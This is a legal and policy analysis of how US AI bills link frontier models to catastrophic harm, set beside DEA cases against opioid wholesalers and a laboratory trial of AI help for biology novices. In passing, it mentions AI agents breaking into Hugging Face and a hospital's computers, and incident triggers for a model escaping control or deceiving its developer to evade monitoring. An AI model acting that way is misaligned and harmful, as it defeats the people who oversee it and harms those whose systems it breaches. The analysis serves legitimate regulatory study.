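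The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) ties catastrophic risk to a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Storage matters because thieves can steal model weights, and "use" includes the developer's own staff running the model internally. The bill uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss. Separate scams that took $1,000 from each of two million people would probably not count either, despite the $2 billion total, because they would not be a single incident.

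The definition uses "material" in two senses. The risk must be material, which concerns how likely the harm is, and the developer's conduct must materially contribute to the harm, which concerns how large a part it played. "Foreseeable" serves the same purpose as proximate cause in court. A criminal's choice to use the weapon cannot by itself excuse the developer, because the definition expressly covers helping someone else develop or release a weapon.

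The sponsors changed California's weapons clause by adding cyber weapons to the list and replacing "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". The addition matters because under SB 53 a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Attacks by a gang that uses a model to write its tools but directs every step itself fall outside California's definition.

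### What counts as publicly available

The FRONTIER Act excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The baseline is therefore what people could learn from libraries, search engines and human experts without general-purpose AI. A developer cannot excuse an answer by showing that a rival's chatbot or an old, freely downloadable model would have given the same one.

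SB 1047 was more generous to developers. It ruled out only covered models as an alternative source, so a developer could have pointed to a small free model as an excuse. That gap would have widened every year as cheap models caught up with the previous year's expensive ones. The newer wording also prevents two developers from each blaming the other's model when an attacker could have used either, which the but-for test allows.

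The baseline is less helpful when a regulator has to choose a remedy, because suspending one hosted model may prevent nothing if attackers can switch to a rival within the hour. Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do the same. That defense would fail under the House bill's exclusion, since every model Anthropic listed was a foundation model, but it would still be a fair argument that the suspension had done little good.

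The weapons clause refers to help that is "not publicly available" but does not repeat the exclusion's words about foundation models. A developer could therefore argue that help from a freely downloadable model is publicly available, so its own model's help falls outside the clause. The exclusion suggests that the sponsors did not want this result, but a court could conclude that they left the words out on purpose. Text copied from a chatbot onto a public website raises a similar problem, because the definition does not settle whether its source is the website or the chatbot.

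The exclusion for other software adds less. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but the main definition already requires a material contribution. At most, the exclusion confirms that a model's involvement alone is not enough. A developer is not responsible when a hacker breaks in with standard tools and asks the model to translate the ransom note. But if the model wrote the exploit, the developer cannot use the exclusion just because another program delivered it.

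A hypothetical attack shows why the wording matters. Suppose a gang gets a hosted frontier model to write code that shuts down a regional power grid and does $1.2 billion in damage. No website or manual has anything like the code. But an older model, free to download and too small to count as a frontier model, could have written an equivalent, and the gang would have used that instead, so the frontier model is not a but-for cause of the damage.

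SB 1047 would probably have excluded this harm, because the older model is a source other than a covered model. SB 53 does not apply to it either, because the gang stayed in control of the attack and the help did not concern a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 53's public-information exclusion would not help the developer, however. The FRONTIER Act does apply if the code is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill leaves undefined, and if "publicly available" is interpreted against the developer.

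### Which incidents need harm

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- the model gets out of control
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

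Of the listed incidents, only the materialized risk requires harm, and the harm must come from a risk of catastrophic size. A model that helped kill 30 people in an attack that could never have killed many more would not be reportable on that ground. SB 53 has the same list, but it counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury. The House sponsors removed that condition for both.

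A developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review every developer report and may review public ones. Failing to report can cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

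For the harm category, the developer is the first to judge how much its own model contributed. It has three days to do so and an incentive to find the contribution small. The other three categories do not require that judgment. For example, a company can know that someone has stolen its weights long before anyone knows what the thief did with them. This seems the best practical reason for a regulator to accept triggers that do not depend on harm.

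After an incident, the Under Secretary can order a new outside assessment of a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Under Secretary does not have to find that the model caused anything. This is the closest the bill comes to opening a license review, but the result is weaker than a license condition. The assessor can recommend corrections, and the developer must reply in writing with what it has done or intends to do. The section does not itself require the developer to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary's rules may.

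### Registration for developers, licenses for assessors

Under this bill, a "large" developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model, but no developer needs the government's approval. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. To register, the company pays a fee and submits a form identifying itself, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse or cancel a registration because a model is dangerous.

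The licenses in the FRONTIER Act go to independent verification organizations, the private assessors that very large developers must hire. Here the bill does tie a license to a question of attribution. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's license on finding that models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That means safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor can keep its license only by proving two things:

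- it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections
- the failure is attributable to the developer's not making those corrections, "and not to any deficiency" in the assessor's own work

An assessor loses its license if it bears any share of the blame for a model's failure, and it has to prove that it bears none. Suppose an assessor warns that a model's protections against jailbreaks are weak and recommends a fix that would have worked, but the developer ignores it and the model turns out to be unsafe. The assessor keeps its license. If it had also missed a second weakness that contributed to the failure, it would lose the license, even though the developer ignored a good recommendation.

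Lawmakers could adapt this for developers by requiring a developer whose model contributed to a serious harm to show that the deployer or user had disregarded its safeguards and that nothing in its own work had failed. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer because it holds the logs. The mandatory penalty is harder to defend. The Under Secretary cannot choose a lesser response to a small fault in the assessor's method, whereas a license review should be able to end with a new condition or no action.

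Victims can sue the same assessor only for death or serious injury "proximately caused by willful misconduct", and they must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor could therefore lose its license over a failure for which no victim could recover damages.

### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model on finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary can make this finding before any harm has occurred, and a past catastrophe is not enough on its own to support it. If the developer has fixed the flaw that led to a catastrophe, the Secretary has no ground for an order, regardless of who was to blame.

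The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order must describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting it. It lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on fresh findings. Without renewal, a suspension can therefore last at most 135 days.

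A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must provide the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that standard, but in federal contracting rules on suspending contractors, the same words mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

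Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under these rules Anthropic would have received reasons on the first day but might never have had a court review them.

The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order. Secretary Lutnick cited "diversion risks" when he explained its withdrawal, and an official who gave that reason from the start could argue that section 8 did not apply.

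An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model by default, and later models that depend substantially on its outputs for training. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. This does not include a stranger who runs a downloaded copy alone.

### Other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, supports, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill ties the government's power to harm that has already occurred. Its damage trigger covers unintended conduct, such as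 an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers while pursuing some harmless task. The trigger is poorly suited to misuse, because a model that carries out an attack at a criminal's request has done what its user intended. It would apply in that case only if the law looked to the developer's intentions instead.

Anthropic's draft bill, like section 8, requires an imminent risk, but the government would also need a judge's approval. Under section 8, the Secretary acts first and a court may review the order weeks later. Anthropic has an obvious interest in slowing the government down after June. Still, judges can rule on urgent requests within hours, and if officials had needed a judge's approval, they would have had to describe the Amazon jailbreak. A judge's review helps less when the evidence is classified or a dangerous model is already spreading.

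The American AI Security Act, proposed on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is the proposal closest to a true license. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The review would come before any harm, and a substantial change to the model would require another one. The reported terms do not provide for reopening a clearance because of an incident.

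The Senate proposals in Crowell & Moring's survey either avoid the question of whether a model caused harm or leave it to courts. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has a policy framework that would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed. Mark Warner of Virginia proposes a testing process led by the government's standards institute. Bernie Sanders' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new agency exists, regardless of what any particular model has done. Only the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, depends on harm that has already happened. It would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents for damages over hacking incidents, so a court would decide what caused the harm.

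### Objections and the state of play in December 2026

In a release from his office, Rep. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models without undermining innovation. The drawback of that focus is the thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four incident triggers need no harm, and objects that the government can see a lot but "still only act on large events". This is true of suspension orders, which require a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The power to order a new assessment is a partial exception, although it applies only to the very largest companies. A model that contributed to a string of smaller attacks could lead to many reports but no order.

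The louder dispute has been over state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan wrote that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, who objects to a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July clause is narrower but has no end date. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued for one national standard, partly because states define AI products differently.

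Schruers has a point about attribution, since the same incident could be reportable to the federal government but not to California. But a single federal definition would fix the meaning of "materially contribute" for everyone before any court or regulator had applied it.

Trahan has since moved toward the states, releasing an outline on November 19 under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted on November 29 that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. It is unclear whether the definition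 of catastrophic risk will change.

The July text has not formally advanced. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted the committees to amend and vote on it in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. By November 18 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

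Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau and colleagues, but Trump can veto what they pass. Lieu plans to push his kill-switch bill in the new Congress. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Anthropic's draft has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

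### The nearest test for each text

| Text | Words that link model and harm | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | material uplift |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | "materially contribute" | substantial factor |
| FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | "materially contribute", with help "not publicly available" | substantial factor, with an uplift baseline for weapons |
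| FRONTIER Act, assessor's license | failure "attributable" to the developer and not the assessor | substantial factor, with the burden on the license holder |
| AI Kill Switch Act | systems that cause an incident | but-for |
| Anthropic's draft bill | imminent risk | material uplift |
| American AI Security Act | capabilities that could enable or assist | material uplift |

In the table, "substantial factor" means the loose reading of that test. SB 1047 is the hardest to place, because "caused" would satisfy the but-for test and "materially enabled" could pass for a substantial factor. It is closer to uplift because it grew out of a comparison with and without the model and has an exclusion for information available elsewhere. The Kill Switch Act entry is based on a law firm's paraphrase and could change if the bill defines "cause".

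The power-grid attack would not open a license review under a but-for trigger, because the gang could have used another model. It would open one under a "materially contribute" trigger, because the model wrote the code. Under a material uplift trigger, the result depends on the baseline, since the uplift is large compared with a world without foundation models but close to zero compared with the tools the gang could actually have used.

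## Drug distributors suspended over their customers' misuse

American drug wholesalers have worked since the 1970s under a kind of license that the main AI bills leave out. A company that ships opioid painkillers to pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices illegal drugs and the legal trade in addictive medicines. The wholesaler never meets the person who takes the pills. A doctor writes the prescription, a pharmacist fills it, and a dealer may end up selling the pills on the street. The DEA has still taken away wholesalers' registrations over what happened after they shipped the pills, without tracing any death to a particular shipment.

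### The registration and the grounds for losing it

Under the Controlled Substances Act, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must all register, and manufacturers and distributors may sell opioids only to other registrants. These rules are meant to prevent diversion, the leak of legal drugs into illegal use. The DEA has too few resources to watch every registrant closely, as the Fourth Circuit noted in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), so registrants have to police themselves.

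Section 824(a) of the drug laws lists the grounds on which the DEA can suspend or revoke a registration. Four are matters of record: a false application, a drug felony, the loss of a state license, and exclusion from federal health programs. The fifth, which the DEA used in both cases below, is conduct that makes the registration "inconsistent with the public interest". To judge this for a distributor, the DEA Administrator considers its controls against diversion, its compliance with state and local law, any drug convictions, its past experience with these drugs, and anything else relevant to public health and safety. The Administrator can decide how much weight to give each factor and need not make findings on all of them. The DEA does not have to prove that anyone died, though a death could count under the last factor.

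DEA regulations specify the duties behind "effective controls." A distributor must run a system that detects suspicious orders, including orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a pharmacy's normal pattern, and must report them to the DEA. It must then refuse each suspicious order or investigate it, and may ship only if it finds that diversion is unlikely. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit called these the Reporting Requirement and the Shipping Requirement.

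To revoke a registration, the DEA normally issues an order to show cause, which summarizes its case. The registrant can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision. The Administrator then makes the final decision, which the registrant can appeal to a federal appeals court. If the Administrator finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", the DEA can suspend the registration before the hearing. The suspension lasts until the case ends, including any appeal, unless the government or a court lifts it sooner.

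### What counts as an imminent danger

Congress did not define "imminent danger" until the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016. Under the current *21 U.S.C. § 824*, the danger must be due to the registrant's failure to maintain effective controls or meet its other obligations. That failure must create "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without an immediate suspension.

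This definition requires the company's failure to cause a threat, and the DEA can examine both before anyone dies. A threat of drug abuse is enough. A wholesaler with good controls is safe from immediate suspension even if some of its pills reach addicts. In this respect the drug law protects companies more than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would, since the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model whose developer had done nothing wrong.

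The amendment caused a scandal in October 2017, when *The Washington Post* and the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that the drug industry had lobbied for it. Their main witness was Joseph Rannazzisi, who had run the DEA's diversion office. In *DEA Administrative Decisions*, a review of that year's cases, Hull recalled a "barrage" of press criticism, including the charge that the act had hampered immediate suspensions. The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, argued in a law review article that Congress could hardly have found a better way to end such suspensions for manufacturers and distributors. The word "immediate" makes it difficult to suspend a wholesaler this way because its pills still have to pass through a pharmacy, whereas a pharmacist who hands pills to an addict poses an obvious immediate threat.

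Senator Orrin Hatch, who had sponsored the bill, replied that the DEA and the Justice Department had helped negotiate the wording and that Congress had passed it without opposition. Supporters had also argued that companies needed to know what could make them lose a registration, and that sudden suspensions could leave legitimate patients without medicine. Hatch's reply does not address whether the DEA can still act under the amendment. The timing somewhat supports his side, since by the *Post*'s earlier count immediate suspensions had already dropped from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to 9 in fiscal year 2014, two years before the amendment.

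Court decisions since then have gone both ways. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration* describes a federal judge's ruling that the DEA had not shown an imminent danger under the new definition. A U.S. district judge in Florida refused to lift a suspension in *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon* (2020). Both cases involved pharmacies, so neither resolves Mulrooney's point about companies higher up the supply chain. An AI developer whose models reach the public through other companies' products would be in the wholesaler's position.

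### Cardinal Health's Lakeland center

In 2007 the DEA suspended the registrations of three distribution centers owned by Cardinal Health, one of the largest drug wholesalers in the country. The DEA said that one of them, in Lakeland, Florida, had shipped more than 8 million doses of hydrocodone, an opioid, to customers that the center knew or should have known were diverting the drug. Cardinal paid a $34 million fine and promised to maintain a program to detect diversion. On February 2, 2012, just over four years after the first suspension, the DEA again issued an immediate suspension of Lakeland's registration.

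The 2012 order concerned oxycodone, a stronger opioid, and Lakeland's four largest retail customers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the figures in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012). The last column below is calculated from them.

| Florida pharmacy | Oxycodone doses per month from Lakeland | Multiple of average |
|---|---|---|
| CVS store 219 | 137,994 | 26 |
| Gulf Coast | 96,664 | 18 |
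| CareMed | 59,264 | 11 |
| CVS store 5195 | 58,223 | 11 |
| Average of Lakeland's other Florida retail pharmacies | 5,347 | 1 |

Both CVS stores were in Sanford, a city of 53,570 people with 14 pharmacies. In about three years the two stores accounted for 7.2 million doses, or roughly 134 for every resident. One of their pharmacists told investigators that customers asked for oxycodone brands by their street names. Another called many of her customers "shady", admitted that some prescriptions she filled were probably not legitimate, and had set a daily limit to keep enough for "real pain patients". CVS staff said they had never dealt with anyone from Cardinal, which had left the chain to police itself.

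In Cardinal's defense, its chief executive said the four pharmacies had held valid state and DEA licenses when Cardinal filled their orders, according to Drug Store News' *Judge grants Cardinal Health temporary restraining order against DEA*. They were among about 2,500 pharmacies that Lakeland served. Cardinal said it had cut off more than 375 customers since late 2007 and had repeatedly asked the DEA to name pharmacies it suspected, without success. By the time of the suspension order, Cardinal had also stopped supplying controlled drugs to CareMed and Gulf Coast and had lowered the limits for the CVS stores.

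Michele Leonhart, the DEA Administrator, gave these steps little weight. Cardinal had lowered the CVS limits only after investigators arrived with warrants, and more than 25 other pharmacies were also getting far more oxycodone than the average. She counted the request for names against Cardinal because it suggested the company thought finding bad customers was the government's job.

Judge Reggie Walton at first blocked the suspension and sent the case back to the DEA for a fuller explanation. On February 29 he let the suspension stand. He accepted five considerations, taken together, as a reasonable basis for finding an imminent danger:

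- the prescription drug epidemic in Florida
- Lakeland's earlier failures of control
- the large and growing shipments to the four pharmacies
- the large shipments to the 25 others
- Cardinal's failure to monitor its chain pharmacies despite warning signs

Nobody had to name a patient who had died. The statute leaves the finding of danger to the Administrator, so Walton asked only whether hers was rational, and he was ruling on an emergency request before any full hearing. He did notice that the DEA had compared two months of 2008 with all of 2009 when it claimed that sales to the four pharmacies rose 803% between those years. The later figures still showed steady growth. Cardinal settled that May and gave up Lakeland's right to ship controlled drugs for two years.

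Cardinal would have had a better argument under the 2016 definition. It had already dropped two of the four customers when the DEA issued the order, more than three months after searching Lakeland. Walton thought a careful investigation excused the delay. A judge who had to find a substantial likelihood of an *immediate* threat might have been less forgiving, although the evidence that Lakeland's controls had failed would have been just as strong.

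Walton thought the suspension would not hurt patients much, partly because other wholesalers and Cardinal's other centers could supply the same pharmacies. But if legitimate orders could move that easily, so could some illegitimate ones. Anthropic raised the same objection when it showed that other models could match Fable 5. Leonhart answered that the DEA had to act against every link in the chain, or the problem would only move. That is a reasonable policy for a regulator with authority over all the suppliers, and under it she did not need to show that suspending Lakeland alone would reduce the number of pills on the street.

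### Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller wholesaler in Ohio, lost its registration through the ordinary revocation process. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. Masters settled for $500,000 and set up a computer program to hold any order that exceeded a pharmacy's highest monthly total from the previous six months, came more often than usual or broke the pharmacy's pattern. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and obtain a current report of all the drugs it dispensed. If doubts remained, they had to report the order and refuse to fill it.

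DEA investigators thought this system could work if Masters followed it, but it mostly did not. Employees deleted held orders, or trimmed them until they looked normal and then shipped them. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters wrote down the homes' names. Employees filled other orders "with reservation" but did not report them.

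The DEA issued a new show-cause order in August 2013. The administrative law judge, Gail Randall, recommended that Masters keep its registration. She came close to requiring causation, since in her view the company's failure to follow its own procedures could justify revocation only if diversion was a direct and foreseeable consequence. She found that the government had not shown that the shipments were likely to be diverted, or that the missing pharmacy reports would have revealed anything.

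Chuck Rosenberg, the acting Administrator, rejected Randall's reasoning in the DEA's *Masters Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Decision and Order* (2015). The DEA had relied heavily on sales volume against Cardinal, and Rosenberg agreed with Randall that volume alone did not show that Masters' pharmacy customers were probably diverting drugs. But he held that the government did not have to show probable diversion, because an order can be suspicious on less evidence. It was enough that Masters' failures had made its detection system ineffective.

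Rosenberg had the better argument, because Randall's test depends on evidence that the company had failed to collect. Masters had not asked for the missing pharmacy reports, so nobody could say what they would have revealed. Her test could therefore favor a wholesaler that never checked its customers over one that checked and ignored the results. A causation requirement would likewise benefit an AI provider that kept no logs.

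The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in June 2017. The judges acknowledged that deleting and trimming orders may have reduced the amount of oxycodone that reached pharmacies. Doing so without reporting the orders was still a violation, because an attempt to buy too much is itself strong evidence that a pharmacy is breaking the law, and the DEA combines reports from every supplier to find such pharmacies. Masters lost its registration for withholding information, including about orders it had deleted or trimmed. Rosenberg never had to decide whether the shipments themselves were unlawful.

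The government had argued that a wholesaler that drops a bad customer must review that customer's old orders and report the suspicious ones. Rosenberg refused to hold Masters to this because the DEA had never told the industry about it. The revocation went through the ordinary process and took effect on August 16, 2017, according to the DEA's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc.; Order* (2017). That was four years after the show-cause order, whereas Lakeland's suspension had taken effect almost at once.

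### The Huntington lawsuit

Cardinal did better in court when the city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued it, AmerisourceBergen and McKesson over the opioid epidemic. The three companies together distribute about 90% of the country's prescription opioids. The city and county have nearly 150,000 people, and by 2017 more than one in ten of them were or had been addicted to opioids. The two governments sued for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with the health or safety of a whole community. They wanted money for a plan to repair the damage, and JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) puts the plan's cost at $2.5 billion.

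Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses without a jury and ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of prescription drugs, and that the plaintiffs would have lost even if it did. He found that doctors prescribing in good faith had determined how many pills came into the area, and that the distributors had delivered what licensed pharmacies ordered. He concluded that the distributors' conduct was too remote to be the proximate cause of the harm, which came later through other people's decisions and crimes.

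The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, first asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance. That court declined to answer in May 2025, partly because the facts were in dispute, according to the law firm Dechert (2025). The Fourth Circuit decided the question itself and threw out Faber's judgment on October 28, 2025. It held that the results of over-distributing opioids can be a public nuisance, and that Faber had misunderstood the distributors' duties under the Controlled Substances Act, an error that affected his rulings on proximate cause.

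If a drug distributor has a legal duty to guard against corrupt pharmacies, a pharmacy's misconduct can hardly excuse it, just as a burglary can hardly excuse a hotel that hands out copies of its room keys. Without that duty, the pharmacy looks like an independent wrongdoer who breaks the chain of causation between the distributor and the harm. License duties can therefore make a civil suit easier to win, and an AI license would probably have a similar effect on suits against developers.

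The Fourth Circuit also described evidence that the distributors had avoided their reporting duties. Each set monthly limits on its customers' orders and often raised a limit when a pharmacy came close to it. Some McKesson employees said the company's increases were "almost automatic". From 2007 to 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above its limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

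The judges sent the case back for Faber to reconsider under the correct standards, and held that West Virginia law would allow an order to pay for repairing the harm. They did not find that the distributors had caused the epidemic. Defense lawyers object to such suits in general. Abney and Kalas (2025) noted in *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond* that most courts have been skeptical of using nuisance law for mass injuries.

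The facts explain part of the difference between Lakeland and Huntington, since the cases involve different shipments and Faber found that the distributors had not supplied illicit pharmacies in the Huntington area. But the DEA and the local governments also had to prove very different things. To suspend Lakeland, the DEA needed a rational basis for thinking that Cardinal's weak controls endangered the public. The local governments have to persuade a judge that the distributors acted unreasonably and that this was a proximate cause of a community-wide epidemic. Eight years after they sued, they had a right to another decision from the trial judge.

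### How far the comparison with AI goes

The provider of a hosted model resembles a drug wholesaler in the two ways that matter most, because it sees what its customers ask for and can stop serving them. A license could require it to run a system for detecting misuse, report what it finds, and either cut off a suspicious account or investigate it properly. A provider whose staff routinely dismissed the system's alerts would be in the same position as Masters. A provider that sold access to a large deployer and never asked how the deployer screened its users would repeat Cardinal's mistake with CVS.

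Shared reporting might be even more useful for AI than for drugs. Masters' expert noted that a single wholesaler cannot see what its customers buy from competitors. An attacker can likewise divide a task among several providers' models so that no provider sees anything alarming. A regulator that receives reports from all of them would have a better chance of noticing the attack.

A model provider's job is mostly harder than a drug wholesaler's. A wholesaler's customers are registered businesses, while a model's user may be anyone with an email address. A wholesaler can count pills, so an order of "unusual size" has a fairly clear meaning, but a security researcher and a criminal may type the same request into a model. A wholesaler can also stop the next shipment to a pharmacy, but people can keep copying an answer the model has already given. The provider can see far more than a wholesaler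 because it can read the requests themselves, but doing so means monitoring many innocent people.

Failure of control is also a good substitute for causation only if such failures make harm more likely. Regulators had years of experience with careless opioid wholesalers before they revoked Masters' registration. They know much less about which weaknesses in an AI system's safeguards lead to harm, and Anthropic objected in June that every model has some weaknesses. The drug cases suggest a partial answer. Randall found a single unreported order and thought it too minor to justify revocation, while Rosenberg found hundreds and called the violations "extensive and egregious". An AI regulator could similarly look for a pattern of ignored warnings and treat isolated jailbreaks as flaws to be fixed routinely.

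The comparison fails for open-weight models because their publisher receives no orders and cannot stop a shipment. A regulator that wants to allow some open releases would have to judge the developer's testing and decision to publish.

### Whether a review would open

Under the but-for test, neither Lakeland's nor Masters's license would come up for review. The DEA did not identify anyone who would have avoided harm if either wholesaler had refused an order, and another wholesaler might have filled the order.

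If drug abuse itself counts as the harm, Lakeland's case would probably open a review under the loose reading of "substantial factor". The Lakeland center supplied the pills, and a pharmacist who dispensed them admitted that some of the prescriptions were probably not legitimate. If the trigger required a death, the DEA would have needed evidence it never had to gather. The Masters case is less clear. Rosenberg agreed that the company's sales volumes did not show probable diversion, but his findings about the suspicious orders would support a review.

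A material uplift standard would probably trigger a review of both companies. A wholesaler that does not check its customers makes it easier for a corrupt pharmacy to obtain more pills than its patients need. Masters was a secondary supplier, which a pharmacy could turn to after reaching its main wholesaler's limit. The DEA did not have to measure how much uplift either company provided, which depends on how many other wholesalers were equally careless.

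## A laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices in biology

A regulator that opens license reviews for material uplift would need a way to measure that uplift, which the DEA never needed. The largest public measurement for hands-on work with AI comes from a randomized trial in a biology laboratory, and its results were inconclusive about whether the models had helped.

### The trial and its result

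AI models outscore specialists on many written biology tests, but this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers.

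From June to August 2025, both groups worked in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction beyond some training in safety and in the use of AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI being anything from a serious hindrance to a large help.

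The AI group did better on easier measures. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a method that gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. For a hypothetical typical task of this kind, the model estimated a relative risk of 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence itself, it estimated 1.32.

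The Bayesian estimates deserve less trust than the main result because the researchers chose the method after the trial had ended. They compared it with three similar models, which gave much the same overall effect but differed on individual tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

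### One interval, three answers

The probability of causation, (RR − 1)/RR, turns these estimates into answers to the but-for question, which is whether a novice who succeeded at such a task with AI would have failed without it. A relative risk of 1.4 gives about 29%, so the AI probably did not make the difference. The top of the interval, 2.62, gives about 62%, so the AI more likely than not did make the difference. The bottom, 0.74, gives a negative number, which means there is no causal share, because people with AI would be succeeding less often than people without it.

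Strictly, these are minimum values, because bad advice may have stopped some people who would have managed alone.

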